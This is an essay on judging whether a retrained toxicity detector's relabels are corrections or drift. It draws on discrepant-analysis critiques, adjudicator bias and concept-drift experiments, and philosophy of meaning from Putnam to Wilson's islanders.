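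Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that resolving disagreements always raises the estimates of a test's accuracy. But the estimates before resolution are often too low, so the higher ones may be closer to the truth. In their invented example, the new test's sensitivity is 90 percent against an imperfect reference, and their best estimate of the true figure is 95.6 percent. By their numbers, resolving only the disputed specimens would give 98.6 percent, which is closer but too high. Without checking some of the agreed specimens, nobody could know whether 90 or 98.6 percent was closer.

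This is a fair defence of discrepant analysis as a rough way to adjust for a bad reference, but it doesn't justify reporting the adjusted figure as the test's accuracy. The FDA advises against doing so, calling the method "just a more complicated wrong solution", and recommends publishing the original table of agreements and disagreements, with the resolver's results listed separately.

The guidance isn't binding, and practice still varies. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers investigated every discrepancy for which enough material was left, but kept the findings out of their accuracy figures. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers retested only the disputed specimens for four viruses and took the majority result of three tests as the standard. One of the three was the new test, so whenever it agreed with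 the older test, their shared result became the standard, whatever a third test would have shown.

For relabels, even the old detector's outputs shouldn't count towards the standard, because the old label is as much in question as the new one. A composite standard could count a comment as toxic if either of two panels following the original instructions calls it toxic. The engineers would need to choose that rule before they look at the new detector's results, as the FDA recommends for any reference standard that experts construct.

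### Judging some of the agreed items

The main remedy is to have people also judge a random sample of the agreed items and to weight the results. In the example with 10,000 comments, adjudicators could judge all 500 disputed comments and a tenth of each agreed group, which is 70 that both detectors labeled toxic and 880 that both labeled non-toxic. On average, they would find 16 toxic comments among the 880. Each sampled comment represents ten, so the average estimate for all 8,800 would be 160, which is the true number.

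The results would be badly off without the weights, because disputed comments make up a third of the sample but only 5 percent of all comments. The estimate also has some sampling error. The new detector's estimated catch rate is 74 percent with 16 toxic comments among the 880 comments, but it would be 77 percent if there happened to be 12 and 71 percent if there were 20.

Sampling can still save a lot of work. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, it takes little more than half as many resolver tests as running the resolver on every specimen in an equally precise study. Alonzo and Pepe calculate that retesting only half of the specimens that both tests called negative would increase the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by just 15 percent in the chlamydia study.

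A large study from Thailand shows how much the undisputed cases can matter. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with 13 regional graders on 25,326 retinal photographs from the national screening programme. Retina specialists adjudicated the disagreements that could affect a referral. For the main results, the researchers assumed that the algorithm and the grader were right whenever they agreed. By that standard, the algorithm detected 96.8 percent of the images with moderate or worse retinopathy, and the graders detected 73.4 percent.

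The researchers also had the specialists judge a random 5 percent of the images on which the algorithm and the graders agreed. The specialists rejected the shared verdict on about 4 percent of this sample. When the researchers extrapolated this to all the images with a shared verdict, the algorithm's sensitivity fell to 86.2 percent and the graders' to 61.1 percent.

The algorithm's lead grew slightly, from 23 to 25 percentage points. But its estimated miss rate rose from about 3 in 100 diseased images to about 14, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use it on its own. The paper's abstract gives only the higher sensitivities.

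Even the comparison needs some caution. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that most of the disputed images were fairly ambiguous and that the specialists tended to err on the side of finding disease. This is sensible in a screening programme, but it favoured the algorithm because the algorithm reported disease more often.

### Hiding which cases are in dispute

A leaning like this can decide the result when most relabels go in the same direction. In RealToxicityPrompts, about 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and only 232 gained it. A reviewer who saw only these prompts and always answered "non-toxic" would agree with the new scores on about 98 percent of them. The engineers can detect such a reviewer by mixing in control prompts that both versions of Perspective called toxic.

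Controls also help with masking, which keeps adjudicators from knowing which items are disputed or which label is new. If adjudicators know that every item is disputed, they can infer one detector's label from the other's. The mix of items may also affect how adjudicators judge them.

Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, tested screening software on 8,271 patient visits in South London. For 32 eyes, the software had found no disease in at least one of its settings, but human graders had originally marked them for referral. To hide which eyes were in dispute, the researchers added 48 control eyes on which software and humans had agreed. They sent all 80 in random order to graders from other screening programmes, who didn't know the earlier results.

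Eleven senior graders decided each case. An eye needed a referral if at least eight of them thought so, and didn't if three or fewer did. Four of the disputed eyes fell in between, and the researchers left them without a grade. The graders rejected the original referral for nine others, including an eye that the screening service had first placed in the most advanced stage of the disease.

This is a good design for judging disputed cases fairly. But Goatman and colleagues used the controls only for masking, and they still calculated accuracy as if software and humans were right whenever the two agreed. Forty-eight controls would also be too few to estimate how often both make the same rare mistake.

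### The pull of a displayed label

Concealing which label is new doesn't help much if adjudicators see only one label and tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this tendency with 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five crowd workers tagged each quote with themes from a fixed list. Without suggestions, the workers' majority choices included 40 percent of the tags that GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags first, the figure rose to 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the tags appeared on the screen.

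One version presented the tags as suggestions, without mentioning AI, and its result fell within the same range. A displayed label can therefore sway people who don't know it comes from a model.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. The task has no answer key, so some of the increase may come from GPT-4 pointing out themes that the workers would have missed. But the higher score isn't independent evidence that GPT-4 was right, and neither is an adjudicator's approval of a new label that they were shown before deciding.

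In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. People caught 82 percent of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31 percent of errors that could not be spotted without applying the written rules for what counts. A mistaken toxicity label is more like the second kind. People also accepted more wrong figures when they had to type in the right value to reject one.

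The experiment shows that human checkers can miss most of the errors that depend on a definition, even when the definition is on the same screen. Every participant saw a supposed AI answer, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

The safest procedure is to show adjudicators the item without any label, record their answer, and compare it with the detectors' labels afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes an annotation project that hid the model's labels until annotators had made their first judgments. The model then helped to find clues they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. An expert later adjudicated a subset chosen mainly for its disagreements, and the resulting labels became the reference, so mistakes that people and model shared could have survived.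 But anyone with the annotators' answers from before and after they saw the model's labels can see which ones changed.

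## Whether the adjudicators' own concept stays fixed

Hiding the detectors' labels stops adjudicators from copying them, but the adjudicators' own standard can still change as they work. If it does, they may be answering a different question from the one the first annotators answered. Researchers have measured such changes over periods from a single experimental session to several months.

### When blue dots become rare

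In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the other, that share fell in steps from 50 percent to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. The group with the constant share judged each shade the same way at the end as at the start, but the group that saw fewer blue dots over time began to call some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue.

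People widen a concept when its instances become rare. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. Six further studies varied the set-up.

| What changed | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that blue dots would become less common | 39 | "blue" still widened |
| An instruction to stay consistent, for some with the chance of a $10 bonus | 91 | "blue" still widened |
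| A sudden drop in blue dots, for some | 37 | "blue" still widened |
| Blue dots became more common | 22 | "blue" narrowed |
| Faces, judged as a threat or not | 48 | "threat" widened |
| Research proposals, approved or rejected | 84 | "unethical" widened |

Offering a bonus reduced the effect a little. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect was about 30 percent smaller for people who had both the instruction and the chance of a bonus than for people who had neither. The instruction alone didn't reduce it.

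The study of research proposals comes closest to adjudication. Students played members of an ethics board and read 240 short proposals at their own pace. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. (One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant described as a remedy for itching that actually causes it.)

The students may have changed what they meant by "unethical", or they may have kept the same meaning and applied it with a growing bias. In a relabelling project, a change in meaning would produce drift, while a growing bias would produce new errors. The experiments don't show which happened, but in both cases the later verdicts are a poor guide to the concept people started with.

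### Feedback reverses the effect

People who search for rare things often make the opposite mistake. In a simulated baggage check, they missed a larger share of the guns and knives when 2 percent of bags held a weapon than when 50 percent did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference depends on whether people are told if their answers are right.

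The analysis covered 51 people who judged blue and purple dots both with and without feedback. In the feedback condition, the screen showed after each dot whether they had been right, according to a boundary the researchers had set. The share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent in both conditions. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, which replicates the 2018 result. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue.

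Lyu and colleagues suggest that people attend to different things with and without feedback. Without feedback, someone who keeps answering "no" may suspect that they have become too strict, and become more lenient. Nearly all the dots are now purple, so with feedback the same person sees that most of their mistakes are false alarms and becomes stricter.

A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave the same pattern for people who did the round without feedback first. Those who did the round with feedback first kept their stricter standard afterwards and didn't widen the category.

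Adjudicators seldom get feedback, since nobody would need them if the right answers were known. On this evidence, they should tend to widen whichever category is rare. But Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners showed no shift in either direction without feedback, although they became stricter with it. Professional training may keep a standard more stable than a few minutes of practice with dots does, but the study covers only one profession and one task.

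### What a batch of disputed cases does to judgment

A batch of disputed cases leaves out most of the plainly toxic and plainly harmless comments. In the earlier example with 10,000 comments, 10 percent of all the comments were toxic, but 36 percent of the disputed ones were. Someone who moves from the whole stream to the disputed batch sees toxic comments become more common, like the people who saw blue dots become more common, and may narrow their concept of "toxic" as a result.

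The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a model in 1965 that shows how this could happen, and Levari argued in 2022 that it can explain the results with the dots. In Parducci's range-frequency model, a person's impression of an item is

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

where R is the item's position between the mildest and the most extreme items in the set, F is the share of items that are milder, and w is the weight the person gives to the range. Suppose that w is 0.5, and that the comment "You write like a drunk toddler. Give up." has a severity of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

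| What the judge has been reading | Range of severity | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary comment section | 0 to 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Disputed cases only | 30 to 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Comments that users reported as abuse | 0 to 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

A judge who calls everything above 0.6 toxic will label the comment toxic in an ordinary comment section but not among disputed cases, even though the judge hasn't learned anything new about the comment or consciously changed a rule.

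The direction of the shift depends on what the first annotators had been reading. If they had been reading reported abuse, the comment looked mild to them, and it will look worse to an adjudicator who sees only disputed cases. Engineers could test for this by giving two groups of adjudicators the same disputed comments and also showing one group a normal mix of other comments.

### Concepts that develop during labelling

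A standard can also change because the material raises questions the labeller hadn't considered. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. Someone labelling web pages about cats, for example, may not have decided whether lions count until a page about lions comes up.

In the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) describes how nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7 percent of the pages the same label both times.

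That figure alone doesn't show that anyone's concept had changed. Suppose a person with a fixed concept answers a yes-or-no question about the same pages twice, slipping at random on one page in ten each time. The two labels for a page will match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Random slips should turn "yes" into "no" about as often as "no" into "yes". If a person changes 37 of the 200 labels, a 19 to 18 split looks like random slips, but a 27 to 10 split would be very unlikely unless the person's standard had changed. Amershi reports that a test of this kind found significant changes for six of the nine experts.

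Kulesza and colleagues designed "structured labeling" to help people manage such changes. People could sort the pages within "cat" and "not cat" into their own named groups, such as "lions" or "cat posters", and could later move, merge or split the groups. Someone who decided that lions don't count as cats could then move all the lion pages to "not cat" at once. People with this tool revised more labels than people with an ordinary labelling screen, and their labels were more consistent.

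This consistency is useful for training a detector, but it comes from applying the latest version of the concept to every item. If the first detector learned from labels that counted lions as cats, moving the group of lions out of that category makes the new labels consistent with one another but not with the original concept.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw something similar when nine practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the output, but they discovered many of them only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

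Some practitioners added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two of them at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. An answer with one common noun among three entries would fail at the start of the session and pass at the end.

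One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues see this as a problem because they want automatic graders to match the user's current opinion. But it is closer to what engineers need to certify a correction, because the practitioner applied the earlier standard despite having a new opinion.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, though they might have, since the sessions allowed only up to 40 minutes for using the tool. The criteria changed in response to the model's particular outputs, and a new model would produce new outputs. The researchers compare this to a court, which keeps refining its standards as new cases arrive.

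### How often people repeat their own labels

Few projects check whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported doing so.

The researchers then ran their own test, in which sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and labelled them again after two weeks. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items, so they resemble disputed cases. The workers repeated their own label 74 percent of the time overall, 69 percent when judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective, and 81 percent on a grammatical question about whether a word refers to something.

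The researchers hoped to use these rates to distinguish ambiguous items from subjective ones. They expected people to disagree with both themselves and others on ambiguous items, but only with others on subjective ones. But when two specialists sorted the items by hand, their categories didn't match the rates, and they often disagreed with each other. *Consistency is Key* therefore gives good evidence that labels are unstable, but no reliable way to tell why a particular label changed.

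In a hate speech experiment reported in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people who spoke both German and English label 96 texts twice, at least two weeks apart. Half the texts were in the other language the second time. Individuals repeated 74.5 percent of their labels, but the majority label stayed the same for 88.4 percent of the texts, because some of the individual changes cancelled out. Taking a majority would not cancel out a shift that everyone shared.

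Experts may also apply their own labels inconsistently over time. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The reader repeated the task for each myth five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The reader had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. But the functions had names and no definitions, which left the reader a lot of freedom in applying them.

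Labels that follow detailed rules can be far more stable. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a single annotator, its author, who marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The documents use many stock phrases, so the same words came up again weeks or months later, when the annotator had no record of the earlier decision. Agreement on these repeats was above 99 percent, both for parts of speech and for how words depend on one another. The author calls this an upper bound, because consistency is easiest on repeated phrases.

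People can also come to agree with each other while moving away from their own earlier labels. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored some of them. Their first scores barely correlated with each other. Their second scores correlated at 0.68, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. An engineer who saw only the second round would see reasonable agreement and could not tell that both annotators had changed their scoring.

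### Whether reflection keeps a standard in place

A natural response is to ask adjudicators to think harder. The philosophers who use an idealized judge as the standard also expect reflection to remove accidental influences on judgment. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) tested how well this works for professional philosophers.

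They gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one death, and a choice between two responses to a deadly disease. The philosophers' answers depended on the order of the trolley cases and on whether the disease outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. These effects were as large among the philosophers as among the other academics.

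Some participants had to wait before answering, and the researchers encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue were no less affected, nor were those who said they were experts on it. An adjudicator's assurance that they have always understood "toxic" in the same way is therefore weak evidence. These findings may not fully apply to adjudicators, though, because a short pause during a survey allows less reflection than an afternoon's discussion with colleagues, and philosophers use these dilemmas because they are hard.

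People may also fail to notice that a position isn't theirs. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. A hidden flap in the questionnaire then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email might now seem to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

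This phenomenon, called choice blindness, casts doubt on two common checks. Adjudicators who see a record of their earlier label before judging an item again may defend it even if they no longer hold the view behind it. A good argument for a verdict also doesn't show that the adjudicator reached it for that reason or would reach it again next month.

### Stable judgments and changed minds

Jennifer Cole Wright (2010) found in *On Intuitional Stability* that people's judgments about particular cases are often stable, and that people have some awareness of which ones are. This seems to conflict with the philosophers' mistaken confidence that their own judgments were stable. The results may differ because Wright's participants assessed their judgments of particular cases, while the philosophers reported whether they had held a settled opinion before the experiment. If so, it makes sense to ask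 adjudicators how sure they are about each comment, and to give less weight to a relabel when they are unsure.

Someone who changes their mind may have learned something, so instability isn't always bad. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* that annotation can teach people to do the task better. Their 25 annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in 30 dialogues, then in more than 170 others, and then in the first 30 again.

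On average, the annotators kept 65 percent of their labels for each technique. Many of the changes look like refinements. For example, they replaced the broad technique "liking" with the more specific "labeling" 15 times. The experts agreed with one another slightly more in the second round and were more consistent with their own earlier labels than the non-experts.

Markiewicz and colleagues also gave a language model examples from either the first or the second round and tested it on the dialogues labelled between the two. With 30 examples, the overlap between its labels and the annotators' was 0.536 when the examples came from the second round and 0.521 when they came from the first. They take this as a sign that the later labels were better. But the same annotators had labelled the test dialogues, after a session that answered questions about the first round. If their concepts shifted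 early and then stayed fixed, the second round would match the test labels better whether the shift was learning or drift.

The annotators' reports also don't show whether their concept stayed fixed. The annotators said they felt more competent and confident at the end, but people could also feel that way after getting used to a new concept.

### A test with anchor items

Engineers can measure whether today's judges differ from the original ones by using anchor items. These are items with a recorded early label that they mix, unmarked, into the later work. Anchor items can also form part of the sample of agreed items that any estimate of accuracy requires.

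Suppose a retrained detector changes the labels of 1,000 comments from toxic to non-toxic. The engineers add 200 anchors, which are comments that all the original annotators and both versions of the detector labeled the same way. Half of the anchors were labeled toxic and half non-toxic. The adjudicators see all 1,200 comments in random order, without labels. They agree with the new detector on 600 of the 1,000 disputed comments, and they label 24 of the 200 anchors, or 12 percent, differently from the original annotators.

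If 12 percent of the verdicts on the 1,000 disputed comments have shifted as well, 120 of them differ from what the original annotators would have said. Those annotators would then have sided with the new detector on between 480 and 720 comments, so today's majority of 600 might have been a minority at the start.

The direction of the changes narrows this down. If the adjudicators changed 12 toxic and 12 non-toxic anchors, each kind of label shifts 12 percent of the time. Let x be the number of disputed comments that the original annotators would have called non-toxic. Then

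0.88x + 0.12(1,000 − x) = 600

and x is about 632. If all 24 changes went from toxic to non-toxic, 24 percent of the toxic labels shifted and none of the others did. The equation becomes

x + 0.24(1,000 − x) = 600

and x is about 474.

| Shift | New detector's cases today | Its cases under the original judges | Upheld relabels that depend on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent in each direction | 600 | 632 | 44 |
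| 24 percent of toxic labels become non-toxic | 600 | 474 | 126 |
| 48 percent of toxic labels become non-toxic | 600 | 231 | 369 |

The last row is included because labels on disputed comments probably shift more easily than labels on undisputed ones. In the hate speech experiment, individuals tended to change their own answers on the same texts that divided people. In the dot experiments, labels for the clearest blues and purples hardly changed, while labels for the shades in between did. Undisputed anchors could therefore keep all their labels while the boundary of the concept moves. Engineers should add some anchors that divided the original annotators and compare the old and new vote shares.

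A change rate of 12 percent may also be ordinary, since the majority label changed at about that rate within weeks in the hate speech experiment. If the changes were balanced between the two directions, they could be just that kind of inconsistency, but 24 changes in one direction and none in the other would be hard to explain by chance.

Repeating a small set of anchor items can easily fail to reveal a shift in an annotator's standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of phrases like "rather than" in research papers were annoying, and each unknowingly labelled 80 anchor items twice. One annotator gave the same label both times to 67 of the 80, and only two of the 13 changes involved "annoying". But among papers from 2026, this annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6 percent in the first batch to 10 percent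 in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The repeats were too few to show whether the annotator's standard had changed.

Lyu and colleagues suggest adding cases with known answers to experts' work and immediately telling the experts whether they were right, which might keep their standard steady. If anchors were used this way, the feedback would teach adjudicators to reproduce the early labels, including any mistakes. Those anchors could then no longer reveal a shift, so engineers who want to steady the standard and also detect shifts would need a separate set without feedback.

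Even a large and well-chosen set of anchors can't separate learning from drift. Suppose one of the changed anchors is "You killed it tonight, that set was sick", which the first annotators all called toxic because they didn't know the slang. Another is the comment about the drunk toddler, which today's judges no longer count as toxic because it doesn't attack a group. The first change is learning and the second is drift, but both are changes from toxic to non-toxic and add one to the count of changed anchors.

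If all 24 changes are like the first, the judges have become better at applying the original concept, and the 126 relabels in the second row of the table are corrections that the original annotators would have missed. The relabels are drift if all 24 changes are like the second. The early annotators' unanimity doesn't rule out a shared mistake, so someone has to read the changed anchors and work out what the original concept implies for each.

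## Whether the original concept settles the disputed case

Anyone working out what the original concept implies for a changed anchor has to assume that it implies something. Philosophers of language disagree about how often that assumption holds. Some argue that people's words already applied, or failed to apply, to things nobody had yet encountered, so later judges can discover that an old label was false. Others argue that many such cases were open until somebody decided them, even if the people deciding felt they were only following what the word had always meant.

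### When every early speaker could be wrong

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975) that the word "water" had the same extension in 1750 as in 1950, even though nobody in 1750 knew what water was made of. In a passage in *The Pragmatism Reader*, he explains that someone who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water" assumes that it holds the same liquid as most of what other speakers call water. So the word applies to anything that is the same liquid, whether or not anyone can tell.

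Suppose a merchant in 1750 had sold bottles of a clear liquid that was not water but passed every test available at the time. Everyone might have wrongly labelled the bottles "water". A chemist who relabelled them two centuries later would be making a correction, because the old label was false under the concept of 1750.

Saul Kripke defended a related view that began with proper names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Hacking (2007) recounts in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same* that Kripke thought names of species and substances spread the same way. People who have seen little or no gold can therefore use the word "gold", and can be wrong about what is gold.

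In *Individualism and the Mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) added that meaning can depend on other people as well as on the hidden structure of things. In his example, a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* retells it, the patient simply gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

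The patient's readiness to defer suggests that he had always meant by "arthritis" what doctors mean by it, so his belief was false before anyone corrected it. McKinsey sets out the other half of the example, in which only other people's use of the word is different. The same man, with the same personal history, lives in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wide class of ailments of the joints, tendons, muscles and bones. There he fully understands the word, and what he says about his thigh may be true.

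On these views, a later expert can overrule every early annotator without changing the concept, if those annotators left the answer to nature or to the experts. "Diseased retina" fits this condition well. A crowd worker who labelled a photograph healthy would probably accept the correction, like Burge's patient, if a specialist pointed out a haemorrhage. It is less clear that people defer to anyone about "toxic". If a moderator told them that the word covers only attacks on groups, many would reply that the moderator was misusing it.

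Even for natural kinds, samples leave some questions for people to settle. A ring may be a sample of gold, of metal and of jewellery, and pointing at it doesn't show which is meant. Hacking reports Putnam's view that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Ordinary iron is a mixture of isotopes, and Putnam said that whether a sample of a single isotope counts as the same substance "may depend on our interests".

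Kripke and Putnam could also accept the same facts about some objects and disagree about whether people had mislabelled them. Suppose everything people have called a cat turns out to be a robot. Putnam thought that cats might turn out to be robots, in which case the old labels would stand. On Kripke's view, as Hacking describes it, cats are necessarily animals, so the robots were never cats and every old label was false.

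### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann (1945) thought that most empirical concepts leave some possible cases open, which he called "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life. Nobody has ever had to decide whether such a creature would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. He also imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed all the chemical tests for it, but gave off a new sort of radiation. Putnam would expect science to discover whether it was gold. Waismann thought that people might have to change their definition of gold instead.

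He distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word such as "tall" has known borderline cases, which people can settle by agreeing on a height in centimetres. They can't do the same for open texture, because they don't know where the next gap will appear. "Mother" seemed precise until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

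Shapiro and Roberts see three ways to deal with such a case. People can decide it one way or the other, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". A dispute over a toxicity label can end in the same three ways, but adjudicators who may answer only "toxic" or "non-toxic" can't coin a new term. If they could, they might prefer "personal insult" to either label.

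An example from mathematics shows that a case can be open even when everybody agrees on all the facts about the object. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, takes it from Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*. Euler conjectured that every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies

V − E + F = 2

The formula holds for cubes, pyramids and many other familiar solids. Then mathematicians considered stranger ones.

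| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Euler's theorem about polyhedra fails for a picture frame, so either the theorem is false or a picture frame isn't a polyhedron. Some mathematicians dismissed such solids as monsters, while others accepted them and looked for a more general theorem. Shapiro argues that nothing mathematicians had said or done by then settled whether a picture frame was a polyhedron. More careful counting would not have helped, since the two sides didn't disagree about the number of edges. Both approaches later proved fruitful, so the success of either one doesn't show that it matched the original concept.

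Shapiro follows Waismann in thinking that the question "Did the later definition get the earlier concept right?" is too blurred to answer. That seems right for the picture frame, but a definition that excluded cubes would clearly have got the old concept wrong. So open texture is no defense against the charge that a relabel is drift when the case was clear from the start, as the comment about the drunk toddler is under Jigsaw's definition.

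### Whales, fish and jade

People once called whales fish. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Joseph LaPorte (2004) argues that biologists made the word "fish" more precise when they excluded whales, whereas the usual account is that they discovered a mistake. Biologists did discover that whales are more closely related to land mammals than to cod. But on LaPorte's account, the older use of "fish" did not determine whether kinship mattered more than living in the sea and having the shape of a fish, so biologists could have made the word precise in another way without misusing it.

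On this account, changing the label for whales from "fish" to "not a fish" was based on a real discovery but was not a correction. A defender of Putnam can answer that early speakers already meant to group animals by their underlying nature, whatever it turned out to be. The dispute then depends on what those speakers were using the word for. A sailor who used "fish" for whatever people hunt at sea was not wrong to call whales fish, but a naturalist who used it for a natural family of animals probably was.

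Jade looks like a direct test of Putnam's theory, because the word covers two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. According to Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, people used the word in every way like the name of a natural kind until the 1860s. If it had applied only to minerals with the same chemical nature as the original samples, one of the two should have lost the name, but both kept it. LaPorte concludes that "jade" was an everyday kind term with open texture, so its users were free to include the second mineral.

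Hacking discusses the history of the word "jade" in *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007). If carvers and dealers could tell a new stone from the old one and knowingly gave it the same name, they were deciding how to use the word. If they mistook it for the old stone, Putnam can say that they mislabelled it and that the word changed its meaning when the mistake became permanent. The present use of "jade" is the same in both versions, so it can't show which happened.

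Longy rejects LaPorte's solution for another reason. Longy argues that, by the main principles of the theories of kind terms, today's "jade" must still count as the name of a natural kind, and that we therefore need to recognise common kinds as well as scientific ones. A jeweller and a chemist could then sort the same stones differently without either being wrong. An engineer who replaced the jeweller's labels with the chemist's would be changing the concept, even if the chemistry were sound.

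### Wilson's islanders

Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) gives the most troubling example against relying on adjudicators' confidence. Islanders who have never seen an aeroplane call it a bird if they first see one in flight, and a house if they first come across one on the ground. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have.

In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) adapts the story so that both outcomes concern one word. On the island, all birds fly and nothing else does. Edwin, an islander, uses the word "ave" for these creatures. He believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive, and nothing in his use of the word makes one belief more central than the other.

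If Edwin first sees a plane in the sky, he calls it an ave. When it lands and he finds that it isn't alive, he concludes that not all aves are living things. If he first sees a plane on the ground, he says that it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that not everything that flies is an ave. Either way, he ends up knowing the same facts about planes. But in the first case he thinks that "ave" always meant "flying thing", and in the second case he thinks that it always meant "bird".

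Asking Edwin to reflect wouldn't help, because whichever conclusion he reaches will seem to him the only possible one. Asking the other islanders wouldn't help either if they had encountered planes in the same way. In either history, they could just as easily agree, unanimously and sincerely, that the word had kept its meaning.

Something similar may have happened in zoology. Around 1820, naturalists named a type of zebra from Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a distinct type from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. Jackman suggests that if naturalists had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have "discovered" that Grant's zebra lives in most of East Africa and changes gradually towards the south. The name would then have covered the whole species.

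The philosopher Hartry Field's theory of partial reference could describe Edwin's language before he encountered a plane. Jackman reports that Wilson suggested something like it for the islanders. On this theory, the word "ave" partially refers to birds and partially to flying things. A sentence containing it is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

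| What Edwin might say | If "ave" means "bird" | If "ave" means "flying thing" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some aves are tasty." | true | true | true |
| "Aves live only on this island." | false | false | false |
| "That plane is an ave." | false | true | neither |

On this theory, Edwin's original concept leaves the case undetermined. Neither label for the plane is true under that concept, so neither can correct the other. Most of Edwin's ordinary statements are still definitely true or false, which explains how he could use the word for years without noticing the gap.

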